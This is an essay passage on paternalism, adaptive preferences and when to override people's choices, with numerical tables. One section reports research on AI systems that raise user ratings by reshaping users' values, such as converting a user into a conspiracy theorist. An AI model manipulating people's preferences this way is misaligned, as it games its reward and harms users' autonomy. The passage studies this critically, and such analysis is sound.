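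### Wanting little because of having little

The strongest reason to look past people's stated wishes is probably that they may have learned to want less than they would with better options. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, describes adaptive preferences as preferences people form in response to their circumstances, typically by reducing their desires to what they are likely to get. Suppose a girl grows up in a village with no school for girls and says she doesn't want to study. A government that relied on stated preferences would conclude that she didn't need a school.

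Berlin saw a similar problem with defining freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. On that definition, a tyrant could make his subjects free by conditioning them to wish for less.

Jon Elster argued that adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have, are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen object to them for a different reason. They judge how well people's lives are going by what people are able to do and be, so on their approach a person can lack something important even if she doesn't mind.

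Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, worries that outsiders who describe the girl's preference as a failure of autonomy are more likely to discount everything else she says about her life. Khader suggests defining adaptive preferences in terms of well-being instead, while allowing for cultural differences. Outsiders could then say that the girl would be better off with a school and still treat her as able to think for herself. The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo has a related concern. She thinks Nussbaum's account gives people one kind of respect but not another that they are also owed.

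This diagnosis is easy to abuse. Almost any contented person could have adapted to something, so a proxy can accept or reject the diagnosis to support the decision she already prefers. Maria may have stayed near her parents because her family taught her that daughters should, and she may have valued independence because the people around her despised anyone who needed help. When patients who depend on carers say their lives are good, one listener may treat what they say as the best available evidence, while another may conclude that they have lowered their standards.

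A safer response is to give people a better option and see what they do. If the government opens a school and the girl still doesn't want to go, her refusal is better evidence of what she values than it was before, though she may need time and encouragement. If the diagnosis was wrong, she has lost nothing. Forcing her to attend would need a much stronger justification. Maria's proxy can look for better options too, such as care at home, but can't watch Maria choose between them.

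### When an unusual choice looks like a mistake

Berlin points out that if everyone agreed about the ends of life, only technical questions would remain, and experts or machines could settle them. Shared values would make it safer to decide for other people, but they would also give a reason to overrule anyone who made a strange choice, since a person who refuses what nearly everybody wants is more likely to have made a mistake.

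Suppose 95% of patients would want a treatment if they understood it, but one in ten of these patients refuses it by mistake, perhaps after mishearing the risks. Of the 5% who would not want it, nine in ten refuse. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients and how they change if more or fewer would want the treatment.

| Patients who would want the treatment | Refuse by mistake | Refuse and mean it | Chance that a refusal is a mistake |
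|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |

A doctor who overruled every refusal would usually be right in the top two rows and usually wrong in the bottom two, although patients in every row would have said the same thing. A shared core of values can therefore justify interference that would be a serious error if people's values differed more. Even in the 95% row, the doctor would wrong 45 patients, all of whom have unusual values.

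The doctor can reduce these errors by asking again. If a patient's mistakes on the two occasions are independent, only about 10 of the 95 mistaken patients will refuse twice, compared with about 41 of the 45 who mean it. A repeated refusal therefore has only a 19% chance of being a mistake. Asking again helps less if patients have an uncorrected false belief, because they will probably repeat the mistake.

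The share of people who want something also depends on how specific it is. Plausibly, 95% of patients want to avoid severe pain, but surveys of values give no reason to expect that level of agreement on how much dependence people would accept to live longer.

### AI systems that change what people want

Thomas's doctor can change what he wants by describing an operation differently. An AI system that talks to someone every day has many more opportunities to change what they want. If its designers train it to satisfy that person, it may learn to change their wants to ones that are easier to satisfy.

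*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows how a system could get higher ratings by changing a person's values. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes. He rates the first experience at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. After three rounds, his ratings add up to +100, so a system that maximises his ratings over this period will convert him. By his original standards, the same three rounds are worth −300.

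The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences a system should serve. The table describes six of them.

| Preferences the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It changes people so that they are easier to please |
| Those the person ends up with | It can manipulate people, provided they approve afterwards |
| Those the person starts with | It may stop people from changing their minds |
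| Those the person would have developed without the system | It can't help people to improve on them |
| One privileged set, such as extrapolated preferences | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it may make the person abandon it |
| Every set the person could come to have | It may be unable to do anything that all of them accept |

An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why extrapolated preferences don't solve the problem. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he would hate being one. An assistant that treated his ambition as his true preference would push him into a life he would then want to leave.

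The most cautious rule, in the last row of the table, lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. Maria's proxy similarly looks for conclusions that different versions of her share. But one version of Bob wants the conspiracy theories and the other doesn't, so the rule requires the system to leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues doubt there is a neat solution, but they are somewhat encouraged that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

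These examples show what a system could have an incentive to do, but not how often systems do it. Rahman and colleagues found that conversations with chatbots shifted people's reported values only briefly, but did not test months of daily use.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles instead of trying to satisfy each user's preferences as fully as possible. They argue that developers already do this to some extent. When people rate a chatbot's answers for training, they usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they would personally want.

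Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits it is uncertain what a person values, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one situation apply in another. When she faces a hard choice, the assistant helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know the best answer. It also lets her values change without manipulating them.

Such standards are useful but don't settle some difficult cases. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, which is a reason to refuse, but they also want assistants to respect autonomy, which favors placing the order. The assistant could remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask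 whether she has changed her mind, but it would still have to decide whether to believe her if she said yes.

They think society should negotiate these standards, so that people can at least argue about them in public. Until then, developers will have to decide for themselves how far an assistant may go against a user's request.

### Comparing the possible responses

An observer who thinks someone is making a mistake can defer to her, inform her, ask her what she wants, nudge her or override her. Suppose the observer is right with probability *p*. Changing a mistaken choice gains the person 10 and changing a sound one loses her 10. The expected value of a response is then

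value = 10 × [*ph* − (1 − *p*)*f*] − any other costs,

where *h* is the chance that the response changes the choice if it is mistaken, and *f* is the chance that it changes the choice if it is sound.

The table uses illustrative figures and leaves out other harms, including any loss of autonomy. It assumes that a nudge sways half of people, mistaken or not, and that information corrects 60% of mistaken choices but puts people off 10% of sound ones. It also assumes that when an observer asks a direct question and acts on the answer, the answer is right 90% of the time.

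| Response | *h* | *f* | Value if *p* = 0.5 | Value if *p* = 0.7 | Value if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nudge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Inform | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| Override | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

At *p* = 0.7, overriding is worth 7 − 3 = 4. Informing is worth almost as much, so it becomes the better choice if overriding does even a little harm to autonomy. If that harm is more than 4, doing nothing would be better than overriding. Overriding also looks worse when a wrong override does more harm than a right one does good. If changing a sound choice would do the person 30 units of harm, overriding would be worth 7 − 9 = −2.

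All else being equal, asking is better than overriding whenever the person's answer is more reliable than the observer's judgment. If her answer is right with probability *r*, asking is worth 10(*p* + *r* − 1) and overriding is worth 10(2*p* − 1), so asking is better when *r* is greater than *p*. A bystander can reasonably grab the man on the bridge because there is no time to ask him, and a nurse can stop a delirious patient from pulling out a tube because his answer would be unreliable. Asking also takes time. An AI assistant that checked every small decision would be very annoying, so it may do better to guess when the user can easily undo the result.

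Some philosophers would deny that a large enough benefit can outweigh a loss of autonomy. In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. One is utilitarian and can support only a presumption against interference. The other rests on the absolute value of free choice, though Dworkin thinks even this allows some kinds of paternalism.

*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes a further, practical argument that allowing paternalism does more harm than good in the long run. Overconfidence is one way this could happen. If observers think they are right 70% of the time but are right only half the time, then on the table's figures overriding people's choices gains nothing on average, and people still lose control over their own lives.

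Maria's proxy can't ask, inform or nudge her. The proxy can't defer to her either, because she never made a decision about this treatment. If the proxy thinks there is a 70% chance that treatment would suit Maria, and the stakes are equal, accepting it has an expected value 4 higher than refusing it. Accepting it doesn't override any decision she made, so it takes little autonomy from her.

If Maria had signed the form refusing treatment, her proxy's decision to accept treatment would be much harder to justify. Even relatives who can predict a patient's answer may not be able to tell when that answer is a mistake. The proxy would need specific evidence that Maria had misunderstood, such as a letter describing the ward she was afraid of. A general belief that most people want to live would not be enough.
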